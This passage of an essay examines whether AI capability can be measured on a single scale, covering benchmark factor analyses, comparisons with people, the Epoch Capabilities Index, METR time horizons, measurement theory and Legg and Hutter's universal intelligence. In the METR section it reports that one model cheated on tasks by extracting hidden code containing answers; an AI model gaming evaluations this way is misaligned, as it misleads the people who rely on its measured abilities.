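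The most direct test would be to train a model on one skill and measure the others. If further training on programming also made the model better at law and chemistry, that would favour the deep reading, while improvement only in programming would favour the contingent one. Epoch AI notes that developers spend heavily on training data for particular industries. They would have less reason to do so if the deep reading were correct, but the spending isn't conclusive, since such training might also help with other tasks.

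Epoch AI proposes a different test, which is to check whether the general component predicts scores on an unusual task that no developer has trained for. But outsiders can't be sure which tasks are unusual, because they don't know what the training data contain. Researchers also pay more attention to a new benchmark when the best models fail it, which biases the selection of benchmarks.

Haznitrama and colleagues came close to this test when they gave ten models three tests that psychologists use on people. The combined score correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on 11 ordinary benchmarks, as the deep reading predicts. But one part, a set of visual puzzles in which the test-taker chooses the missing piece of a pattern, correlated at only 0.09 with that average. Ten models are too few to estimate either correlation precisely, but the contrast suggests that a general score predicts results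 on most new tests well, with occasional exceptions where it predicts almost nothing.

*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody needs to settle the question in order to evaluate a model. It proposes measuring generality, defined as expected performance across a range of tasks, without assuming that any hidden ability causes that performance. For example, an engineer can try to build a robot that plays handball, badminton and polo without believing in "athletic intelligence". This avoids the dispute over hidden abilities but again raises the problem of how to weight the tasks, since a robot that is better at polo than at handball will look more or less general depending on how much weight polo gets.

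### People on the same tests

All these studies compare language models with one another. A single dimension fits much worse when people are included. Most people solve nearly all the puzzles in ARC-AGI, a test of abstract patterns in coloured grids, but do little better than guessing on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Many models show the opposite pattern, so no single ranking of people and models can match the results of both tests.

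In the summer of 2026, a group of researchers tried four dimensions instead. They used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together from the scores. The test-takers were models and groups of people, ranging from average people to committees of experts. Each test-taker has four abilities, and each benchmark has a weight for each ability. The method adds up the weighted abilities and compares the total with the benchmark's difficulty, so a strong ability can make up for a weak one.

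The researchers named the four axes after the benchmarks that best defined them:

| Axis | Typical tests | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract visual puzzles | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate-level science, hard mathematics | Above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | Long software and office tasks | About level with a skilled generalist |
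| Legacy question answering | Older reading and common-sense tests | Unknown, since nobody has tested the newest models |

On one set of chemistry questions, for example, experts in the field got 43% right and the best model got 81%. The researchers attributed this lead more to breadth of recall than to skill at doing science.

Four dimensions will always fit the existing scores at least as well as one, so the researchers compared how well each version predicted scores they had left out. The four-dimension version predicted them better by about 1,000 points, with an uncertainty of 33. That is strong evidence against a single scale for people and models together, but weaker evidence for these particular dimensions. The data fill only 6% of the table of test-takers and benchmarks, with about six scores per test-taker, and repeated runs at first produced different dimensions.

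To get a stable answer, the researchers had to add the assumptions that experts were at least as good as generalists on every axis and that each new model in a family was likely to be better than the last. Both assumptions are partly based on the single-scale view. Even then, four of the ten runs placed some of the human groups differently, mostly on the agentic axis.

People and models can also fail the same test for different reasons. In one test that Haznitrama and colleagues used, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and must avoid boxes that cannot contain one. People mostly had trouble remembering where they had looked, and they scored 98% when they had a record of their moves. The models had that record from the start, yet several scored close to zero on the hard version with pictures. GPT-5's score rose from 63% to 99% when the researchers added a written description, which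 gave it no new information. A low score on this test would therefore indicate poor memory in a person but a different problem in a model.

### Does more computing power raise everything?

Alexander bases his case for treating intelligence in AI as one thing on how developers improved language models. The title of his 2023 essay refers to the "bitter lesson" of the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who held that general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods that build in researchers' knowledge of a problem. Companies trained larger networks on more data, and the networks improved at mathematics, translation and programming without engineers having to design separate machinery for each. Alexander therefore considers "intelligence" a useful name for whatever increases with the extra computing power and data.

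Google researchers came closest to testing this claim by experiment. According to Ilić and Gignac, Anil and colleagues (2023) built versions of one model, PaLM 2, with about 4, 7, 9.5 and 16 billion parameters and gave them 27 tests. Larger versions did better, though not at the same rate on every test. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) examined a public leaderboard and found that the best scores on the first component rose clearly with computing power, while those on the second and third stayed almost flat. Newer models on that leaderboard also had better training methods, so computing power may not explain all of the improvement.

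Seen this way, Kearns's finding supports Alexander's view. A general factor that stands in for size is a nuisance to someone looking for separate abilities, but we should expect one if size improves most abilities at once. However, size accounted for only about 23% to 36% of the variation in the general factor, which correlated with the number of parameters at 0.48 in Ilić's study and at about 0.6 in Ilić and Gignac's.

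A critic who replied to Alexander in 2023 thought Alexander had applied to AI an idea that works only for people. Almost all humans have the same basic equipment, including sight, long-term memory, language and control of their limbs, so it makes sense to compare how well it works. AI systems may lack whole parts of it. The critic imagined a "football quotient" with a written test on the rules and a practical test on the pitch. GPT-4 might come in the top 1% on the written test but would score nothing on the practical one, while a trained monkey might do the reverse. The critic considered it a bad question to ask whether GPT-3 is smarter than a self-driving car, but accepted that "intelligence" is useful for comparing GPT-2 with GPT-4, which have similar designs.

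One reader answered that raw computing power might play the role in AI that g plays in people. The reader also expected that once language models could process images as well as text, getting them to program football-playing robots would not take much effort.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they have different groups of systems in mind. Alexander is writing about systems that companies build in much the same way, which are also the ones the benchmark studies sample, while the critic is writing about AI systems of every kind. Correlations would be far weaker in a study that included chess programs, self-driving cars and language models, since a chess program can't drive at all, however well it plays chess.

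### The uneven profile of late 2026

General-purpose models have since gained some of the abilities they lacked for physical tasks. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, gave several of them control of a simulated humanoid robot. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks. The critic's example of a model that scores nothing on the physical test is therefore out of date, and the reader's forecast looks good. Astra's result is still modest compared with what AI can do in mathematics.

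In December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. The model constructed "exotic" spheres, spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly (GeekRadar, *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*, December 2026). The main result comes with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. If people and machines could be ranked on a single scale, a system that could do this should also do ordinary office research easily.

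Current public models do not differ along one dimension. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met Epoch AI's standard for its employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. The model that disproved the conjecture might do better, but OpenAI has not released it. However, several of the public models that fell short are also far better than most people at mathematics.

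The same study shows a weakness in ranking models by one number. GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 are roughly tied on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. But on Epoch AI's own tasks, Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. An employer who relied only on the index would have missed this difference.

These results fit the modest version of the single-scale view when the systems differ greatly in ability. GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-3 at nearly everything, so their ranking hardly depends on how much weight each ability gets, as with Tyson and Alexander's grandmother. The results do not fit a scale that ranks people and models together, because a model can do better than every mathematician on one problem and worse than a competent research assistant on the next.

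Driving tests Pinker's 2022 forecast that superhuman performance was years if not decades away. By June 2026 Waymo's cars had covered more than 270 million miles without a driver, and the company found that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). Driving therefore reached that level within a few years of the forecast. Pinker was more accurate about the method, since Waymo got there by working on driving for well over a decade, and its cars have not become good at anything else.

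Even within driving, the abilities of Waymo's cars are uneven. In November 2026 California barred them from freeways after several drove into a closed construction zone and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Almost all human drivers would stay behind the patrol cars, including many who are more likely than a Waymo to injure someone.

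## Can one mind be "twice as intelligent" as another?

GPT-6.2 Astra is clearly more capable than GPT-3, but saying how many times more capable it is, or that AI capability is growing exponentially, requires a scale with units. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) that nobody has one. The y-axis in the title is the vertical axis of charts of AI progress.

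Lewis compares AI capability with sport. Sprinting and weightlifting have natural units, but skill at football has none. Zinedine Zidane was better than an average professional, who is better than a child in a playground, but nobody can measure either gap. A sprinter twice as good as Usain Bolt would run 100 metres in about five seconds, but it is much less clear what a footballer twice as good as Zidane would do.

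Some parts of football do have units, but measuring them doesn't settle how many times better one player is than another. Zidane did not run ten times as fast as other professionals, and by physical measurements the best players look only slightly better than the rest, but by championships won or lifetime earnings they look many times better. Both kinds of measure rank players in roughly the same order, but the gaps between players differ.

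If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, even if the test is a rough measure. But it doesn't follow that the first is 50% better. That would be true only if marks were almost exactly proportional to mathematical ability.

### IQ points

Psychologists traditionally turn test results into IQ scores by ranking a large sample of people and fitting the ranks to a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Someone who beats 84% of people gets 115 and someone who beats 98% gets 130, however far apart their raw marks were. The steps between scores are equal because psychologists chose a bell curve.

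Suppose psychologists had chosen a different curve that multiplied the score by 1.5 for every 15 points of IQ. IQs of 100, 115, 130 and 145 would become 100, 150, 225 and about 338. Everyone would keep the same rank, but the step from 130 to 145, which equals the step from 100 to 115 in IQ, would be more than twice as large. A ranking cannot show which scale is right. The zero is also arbitrary. Psychologists could just as well set the average at 0, and anyone above it would count as infinitely more intelligent than the average person.

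The number of people ranked also limits how high an IQ can go. The highest scorer among eight billion people would have an IQ of about 195. Hsu's thirty standard deviations above average would be an IQ of 550, which no ranking of human beings could produce.

IQ is still useful. Lewis points out that averages and correlations usually change little when the scale is moderately stretched, which is why IQ can help predict school results without having true units.

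### Chess ratings

Elo ratings, which chess players use, come closer to what Lewis wants. They predict results from the difference between two players' ratings:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400))

A 100-point lead in Elo rating gives a player a 64% chance of winning, whether the ratings are 300 and 200 or 2,900 and 2,800. (Where draws are possible, the formula gives the expected score, with a draw counting as half a win.) The zero is arbitrary, so a player with twice the rating is not twice as good. But raising 10 to the power of the rating divided by 400 converts it into a strength, on a scale with a true zero. A player with three times another's strength has three-to-one odds of beating them, and a player with zero strength always loses. Doubling a player's strength, which takes about 120 rating points, doubles their odds of beating any opponent.

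So one player can be twice as strong as another at chess, in the sense of winning odds. But those odds can mislead when people read them as a measure of something else. In an example from Lewis, Alice is 10% more productive than Bob. An employer who can detect differences of 1% will nearly always hire Alice, while one who notices only differences of 50% will choose almost at random. If Elo ratings were applied to competing for jobs, Alice's lead over Bob would be enormous with the first employer and tiny with the second, though her productivity is the same. The best chess programs no longer lose to people, largely because they don't make clear mistakes, but few people would call them infinitely better at chess.

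Researchers can also treat each exam question as an opponent. The pupil who scored 6 out of 10 has odds of 3 to 2 of answering a question correctly, and the one who scored 4 out of 10 has odds of 2 to 3. The first pupil is 1.5 times as good by marks but 2.25 times as good by odds.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index extends this idea to many benchmarks at once. Its purpose is practical, since most benchmarks soon become too easy to distinguish the best models, and researchers want to compare models that never took the same tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which rests on one equation:

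score = σ(α(C − D))

- C is the model's capability.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale as C.
- α is the benchmark's slope. On a steep benchmark, a small gain in capability raises the score a lot.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%.

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The researchers knew only the scores, 1,324 of them from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and used a computer to search for the values of C, D and α that best reproduced them.

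Suppose three models score 27%, 50% and 88% on a benchmark with a slope of 1. On the logistic curve, these scores correspond to C − D values of −1, 0 and 2, so the second gap in capability is twice the first. If the curve were a straight line, the capability gaps would be proportional to the score gaps of 23 and 38 percentage points, and the second would be only about 1.65 times the first.

| Score | C − D with a logistic curve | C − D with a straight line, first gap set to 1 |
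|---|---|---|
| 27% | −1 | −1 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 88% | 2 | 1.65 |

The data barely distinguish the logistic curve from a line that levels off at 0% and 100%. Lewis notes that when Epoch AI's researchers tried the line, it accounted for 86.8% of the variation in scores, against 86.4% for the curve. The choice mostly affects small gaps between neighbouring models, and the long-run trend looks similar either way.

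A more serious assumption is that every benchmark has the same S-shape, only shifted or stretched. If researchers assume only that more capable models tend to score higher, they can rank the models but not measure the gaps between them. This matters for one of the index's most striking results, Ho and colleagues' finding that progress among the best models nearly doubled in speed around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Lewis found that benchmarks released from 2024 on are about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, and many of them test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which the new reasoning models were good at. The change of tests could therefore have produced some of the acceleration. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, since a real acceleration measured with steeper benchmarks would look the same.

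Ratios on the index are meaningless because its zero point is arbitrary. Adding the same number to every capability C and difficulty D leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. In the 2025 paper, GPT-5's capability is 2.65, which is 35% or 46% above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, depending on the version of Sonnet. On the published index, where Epoch AI set GPT-5 at 150 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, the lead is 15%.

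Epoch AI agrees that the absolute values are meaningless, but it describes the scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about may not rise in step with the index. Ho and colleagues are more cautious, writing that it is unclear what a capability score of 3 means and that a single number "of course" cannot fully capture a model's abilities. They estimate that GPT-5 may have improved on GPT-4 by twice as much as GPT-4 improved on GPT-3, although many people were less impressed by the later step. Sparse data on the older models may explain this mismatch, but if equal steps are supposed to be equally impressive, the mismatch counts against the scale.

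In autumn 2026, the index put GPT-6 Astra at 166, Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored a record 170 on the mathematics version of the index, while Fable 5.1 led on the software version by 167 to 164.

### METR's time horizon

Minutes have a unit and a true zero, and the research organisation METR uses them to rate models. It pays skilled professionals to attempt software tasks, records how long the successful attempts take, and gives the same tasks to AI models. It then fits a curve for each model:

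chance of success = σ(α(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a task takes a person, and h is the model's time horizon, the value of t at which its chance of success is 50%. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes. According to the figures Lewis uses, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 293 minutes in late 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 719 minutes a few months later.

The newer model's horizon, measured in task length, was about two and a half times as long. If capability were proportional to the horizon, Opus 4.6 would be a greater advance than all the AI research before it, because it added 426 minutes to the 293 that the field had reached with Opus 4.5. Few people would say that of one upgrade.

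The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours and does not take the central figure literally. Measured at an 80% success rate, the step was only 40% as large as all earlier progress. But the oddity does not depend on this one model, because every time a quantity doubles, it grows by as much as it had in all the time before.

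Counting doublings avoids the problem. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 the horizon doubled about six times, and from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 it doubled 1.3 times. Lewis prefers this count because the time people need rises steeply as tasks get harder for them. A mathematics PhD student might spend an hour on an exam question that would take Lewis weeks with a textbook, but that does not make the student hundreds of times better at mathematics. The length of a task also depends on who does it. On tasks taken from METR's own code, METR's engineers were about ten times faster than the people it hired.

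Employers pay for labour by the hour, which could be a reason to measure models by the minutes of work they can do, but the evidence that a model is twice as useful if it can do tasks twice as long is poor. As the length of tasks models could do rose from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026, the effect of AI on programmers' productivity in METR's studies went from a 20% loss to a 20% gain, with many caveats.

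Doublings aren't equal steps either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and allowed the relationship between human time and difficulty to curve. They found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both multiply it by ten.

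METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an eight-hour horizon does not mean a model can do a day's work in an ordinary job, where people rely on what they know about the project and their colleagues. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic marking. In May 2026 METR added that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with those tasks. One reason, which METR (2026) had given in January, was that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. In June, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in its standard setup, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the answer. The model's horizon depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts.

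In November METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its full title adds that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish software tasks that take a person about a working week, and time horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

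The rate of doubling is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but never changed the doubling time by more than 10%. If every task took people twice as long as METR recorded, all the horizons would double but their growth rate would stay the same. That makes exponential growth in task length a fairly solid finding, but horizons on other kinds of work may differ. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from the Epoch index with those that OpenAI and Google report for work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long.

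### Is ability a quantity at all?

Joel Michell, an Australian psychologist, has long argued that his field assumes the traits it studies are quantities without testing the assumption. He thinks psychologists should find out whether amounts of intelligence can be added, as measurement requires, before they build an instrument to measure it. Physicists can check this for length by laying two rods end to end. Nobody can combine two minds in a comparable way, and fitting test scores to a bell curve or a logistic curve assumes that intelligence is a quantity without testing whether it is.

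In 1964 the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey showed how to test for such a structure without joining anything together. Their theory, called conjoint measurement, applies when a result depends on two things, as success depends on a person's ability and a question's difficulty. It needs only the order of the results. Imagine three people who answer three sets of questions:

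| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 90% | 75% | 65% |
| Ben | 80% | 60% | 45% |
| Cal | 60% | 50% | 30% |

Ben does better on the easy set than Ann does on the medium one. If abilities and difficulties are quantities, the gap in ability between Ann and Ben must be smaller than the gap in difficulty between easy and medium. Cal does better on the medium set than Ben does on the hard one, so the gap between Ben and Cal must be smaller than the gap between medium and hard. Together, these imply that the gap between Ann and Cal is smaller than the gap between easy and hard, so Cal should do better on the easy set than Ann does on the hard one. But Cal scores 60% on the easy set, and Ann scores 65% on the hard one. Ann beats Ben and Ben beats Cal on every set, so the three can be ranked consistently, but no scale with equal steps fits their results.

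The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch proposed a model in 1960 that passes this test by design. It is the Epoch equation with the same slope for every question. One extra unit of ability multiplies a person's odds of answering correctly by about 2.7 on every question, so a comparison between two people does not depend on which questions they get. "Twice as able" can then mean having double the odds on every question. If one person answers 10%, 50% and 90% of three sets of questions correctly, someone twice as able would answer about 18%, 67% and 95%. Supporters of Rasch regard this as conjoint measurement in practice and as an answer to Michell, because real test results can fail to fit the model.

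Test designers often discard questions that don't fit, which weakens this reply. As Lewis notes, the good fit of the remaining questions is then partly the designers' own doing, and they need some independent check. Michell has also pointed out that the equal steps, oddly, come entirely from people's irregular successes and failures. If chance played no part, each person would pass every question below their level and fail every question above it. Passing ten questions instead of nine would show who was better but not by how much, so a more precise test could destroy the scale. A defender can answer that the irregularity is informative if success really is a matter of probability.

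AI models often succeed or fail consistently on a given task. Nguyen and Fithian report that when METR ran the same model on the same task several times, the results were all successes or all failures in 83% of cases, while a simple statistical model that treated attempts as independent predicted about 60%. A 50% horizon therefore reflects which tasks a model can do more than its luck on each attempt.

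Rasch's model still describes METR's data fairly well. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a version of it and found that the AI models' abilities, once rescaled, were almost identical to their heights on METR's chart, where each equal step up is a doubling of the time horizon. Equal steps on that chart may therefore multiply the odds of completing METR's software tasks by roughly the same factor. Equal steps on the Epoch index do not multiply the odds by the same factor on every benchmark, because the benchmarks have different slopes. One unit of capability multiplies the odds by 2.7 on a benchmark with a slope of 1 and by 7.4 on one with a slope of 2.

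But a scale of the odds of answering mathematics questions correctly is not a scale of mathematical ability, for the same reason that winning jobs is not the same as being productive. Lewis allows that a better theory could solve this problem, as it did for temperature. Early mercury and alcohol thermometers gave different sizes for the same temperature intervals, and scientists took a long time to work out a scale that did not depend on the liquid. But they could calibrate against freezing and boiling points, and AI researchers have few such fixed points.

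### What order alone supports

Alexander's argument from GPT-3 to GPT-9 requires only that the models can be ranked by intelligence. The same is true of some numerical claims, if the numbers measure something other than intelligence. If a company's best model matches one that a rival released eight months ago, the company is eight months behind on any scale of intelligence. Ho and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year. The estimate is rough, but a factor of six has a clear meaning here because computing power has a true zero.

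People can also compare the sizes of some gaps without a unit of measurement. Lewis gives the example of democracy, where the United States is much further from North Korea than from Iceland. In the same way, people can be confident that Opus 4.6 was a smaller advance than all of AI research before it.

To say that progress is speeding up, we need a scale with equal steps. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) links this estimate to the models' progress on the Epoch index. The true acceleration was smaller if a point at the top of the index represents less capability than a point lower down, and larger if it represents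 more.

Calling one mind "twice as intelligent" as another also requires a scale with a true zero, as does saying that intelligence grows by a constant percentage. Ho and colleagues put GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65, which would make GPT-5 about 1.7 times as capable. Their formula for converting capability (C) into an approximate time horizon in minutes, e^(3.69C − 4.58), gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5, which would make GPT-5 48 times as capable. By the same formula, steady growth on their capability scale corresponds to exponential growth in task length. We can calculate how many times longer the software tasks GPT-5 can complete are than GPT-4's, but neither 1.7 nor 48 measures how many times more intelligent GPT-5 is.

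## Could one scale rank every possible mind?

Each scale discussed so far covers only certain kinds of mind. IQ ranks people, for example, and the Epoch index ranks AI models. The most ambitious single-scale view is that one scale could rank every possible mind, from an ant to a machine nobody has designed yet. The writer Kevin Kelly rejected this idea in a 2017 *Wired* essay that presented a popular version of the many-abilities view. The Intrinsic Perspective's *superintelligence is a free lunch* lists his objections, one of which is that intelligence has more than one dimension, so "smarter than humans" is a "meaningless concept".

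A scale could combine any number of abilities into one score if there were a principled way to weight them, so Kelly's conclusion does not follow from the number of dimensions alone. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter had proposed such a weighting ten years earlier.

### Adding up every environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This is close to Pinker's definition, which also mentions goals and environments. Pinker concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, whereas Legg and Hutter added up an agent's results in all of them:

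universal intelligence of π = the sum, over every environment μ, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent. It can be anything that chooses an action in response to what has happened so far, including a person pressing keys.
- μ is an environment. After each action it sends the agent an observation and a reward. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate, including those that involve chance.
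- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. The total can never exceed 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program runs on a chosen computer, the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads. A correct guess earns a dollar. If the coins are fair, the best guess is always 1. If they are biased, an intelligent agent will eventually notice and change its guess. The goal is part of the environment, because the environment determines which actions earn a reward.

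There are infinitely many environments, so if they all had the same weight, the sum would have no limit. Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 to come next. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers and then 58, but 58 is a wrong answer on an intelligence test. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well in simple environments, which count the most. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that takes 30 bits, about one in a billion.

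In the resulting ranking, an agent that acts at random comes near the bottom. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, also scores very low, because it can only play chess and the rules of chess take many bits to describe. A trivial program that records which actions have brought rewards, and usually repeats them, ranks above it. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment it might be in and chooses the action with the highest expected reward, ranks at the top. Legg and Hutter were unsure where people would rank, but thought they might not score very high compared with some learning programs, because much of the human brain is specialised for information from human senses.

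Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because no program can find the complexity of every environment. This does not refute the scale, since a quantity can exist even if we can only estimate it. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) set out to turn the definition into a practical test.

### The choice of machine

The choice of reference machine causes more trouble. A program that is short in one computer language may be long in another, so an environment's complexity depends on the machine. The difference is limited, because one machine can run another's programs through a translator. If the translator is 20 bits long, switching machines adds at most 20 bits to any program. Twenty bits hardly matter in a description of a million bits, but an environment's weight halves with each bit, so they can change the weight by a factor of about a million.

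Hutter himself later helped to show how much the choice of reference machine matters. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) considered an environment in which one first action leads to the maximum reward for ever and any other leads to no reward. On a suitable reference machine, this environment has 99.9% of the total weight, so every agent scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending only on its first action. Choosing which first action is rewarded can therefore put AIXI near the bottom of the ranking. Leike and Hutter also proved that for any agent a computer can run, even one that always does nothing, some reference machine puts it as close to the top as one likes.

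They built these machines to cause problems, and they call them unnatural. Legg and Hutter had expected that switching between simple, natural machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents, and they may be right. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". One could accept only machines that can imitate a standard machine with a short translator, but someone would then have to choose the standard. Markus Müller tried to rate machines by how easily other machines can imitate them, and found that the calculation has no stable answer.

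Some critics also reject Occam's razor as a reason for favouring simple environments. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but does not accept this basis for the weights. Legg and Hutter's formula is therefore exact only after someone has chosen a machine and a reason for the weights, and the mathematics does not determine either choice.

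### Ranking without weights

A ranking can depend on the weights, as it did for the two imaginary systems scored on mathematics and driving. Suppose agent A scores 0.9 in one environment and 0.2 in another, agent B scores 0.5 in both, and agent C scores 1.0 and 0.6. The order of A and B depends on the weights, but C ranks first whatever the weights are because it scores highest in both environments.

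| Agent | First environment | Second environment | Total with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Total with weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.72 |

A beats B with one set of weights and loses with the other, because their order changes when the first environment's weight falls below 3/7, or about 43%. C comes first with both sets, and would with any other positive weights. It leads A, for example, by 0.1 in the first environment and 0.4 in the second, so its weighted total is higher however much each environment counts. Economists and decision theorists say that C dominates A and B.

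One mind dominates another if it does better at every task, so we can use dominance to rank some pairs of minds without a scale. The comparison needs no units, reference machine or agreement about which abilities matter most. Kelly's inference fails because a mind that dominated humans would be smarter than them however we weighted the abilities, even if intelligence had a thousand dimensions.

However, dominance leaves many pairs unranked, such as A and B. If we consider every computable environment, it ranks no pair at all, as Leike and Hutter proved. If two agents ever behave differently, there is an environment that treats them alike until that moment, then rewards one forever and gives the other nothing. Another environment does the reverse. Even a genius therefore does not dominate a fool, because some computable environment rewards the fool more.

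So dominance is useful only for a limited set of environments, such as those that occur in our world or the tasks people care about. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence includes such a limit in the phrase "virtually all domains of interest".

### Running out of numbers

Even if everyone agreed on the order of all minds, ordinary numbers might not be able to express it. Samuel Alexander argued this in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019). He imagined a master agent that designs other agents forever, each significantly more intelligent than the last, but all less intelligent than the master.

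Suppose a significant difference is worth at least one point. If the first agent scores 1, the next scores at least 2, the next at least 3, and so on. The master would need a score higher than all of these, but no number is that high. Scores of 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, with 1 for the master, would put them in the right order, but the gaps would shrink towards zero even though every new agent was a significant improvement. Legg and Hutter's scores all lie between 0 and 1, so the gaps in any endless series of improvements have to shrink in the same way.

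Samuel Alexander (2020) proved in *The Archimedean trap* that the real numbers, which include all whole numbers, fractions and decimals, cannot accurately measure any collection with this structure. The running times of computer programs are a clear example. For large inputs, a program whose running time grows as n³ is far slower than one whose time grows as n², and n⁴ is far slower again. The same holds for each higher power, but a program whose time grows as 2ⁿ is eventually slower than all of them.

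His alternative is to use ordinals, a number system that continues past infinity. The ordinal ω comes after all the whole numbers, followed by ω + 1 and so on. The master agent could have the level ω. In his own measure, an agent sits in an empty room and proves theorems. The higher the ordinals whose descriptions it can recognise, the higher its level.

Samuel Alexander says only that intelligence might plausibly have this structure. The argument also needs an infinite series of minds. Any finite group of minds that we can put in order can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, so the argument does not rule out ranking the minds that will actually exist. It does count against the assumption that gaps in intelligence must fit on a number line, which adds to the doubts about units. Alexander also concedes that true intelligence probably has no complete order, and compares his measure to IQ, which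 psychologists use despite the same problem.

### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, make the fullest case against what they call linear models of intelligence, which rank all intelligent beings at least roughly from less to more intelligent. They define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information, which is close to Legg and Hutter's definition. But they conclude that there are too many kinds of goal and environment for anyone to list and weigh them without being arbitrary. A system that scores 3.56 under one model will score very differently under another that is about as plausible.

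They also object to using people as the standard. A language model achieves nothing in a desert without a power supply, but neither does a person in the deep sea or in midair. People cannot detect electric fields in water or talk to dolphins by echolocation. Judging a chess program by its inability to drive is as unfair as a dolphin judging us by those tasks.

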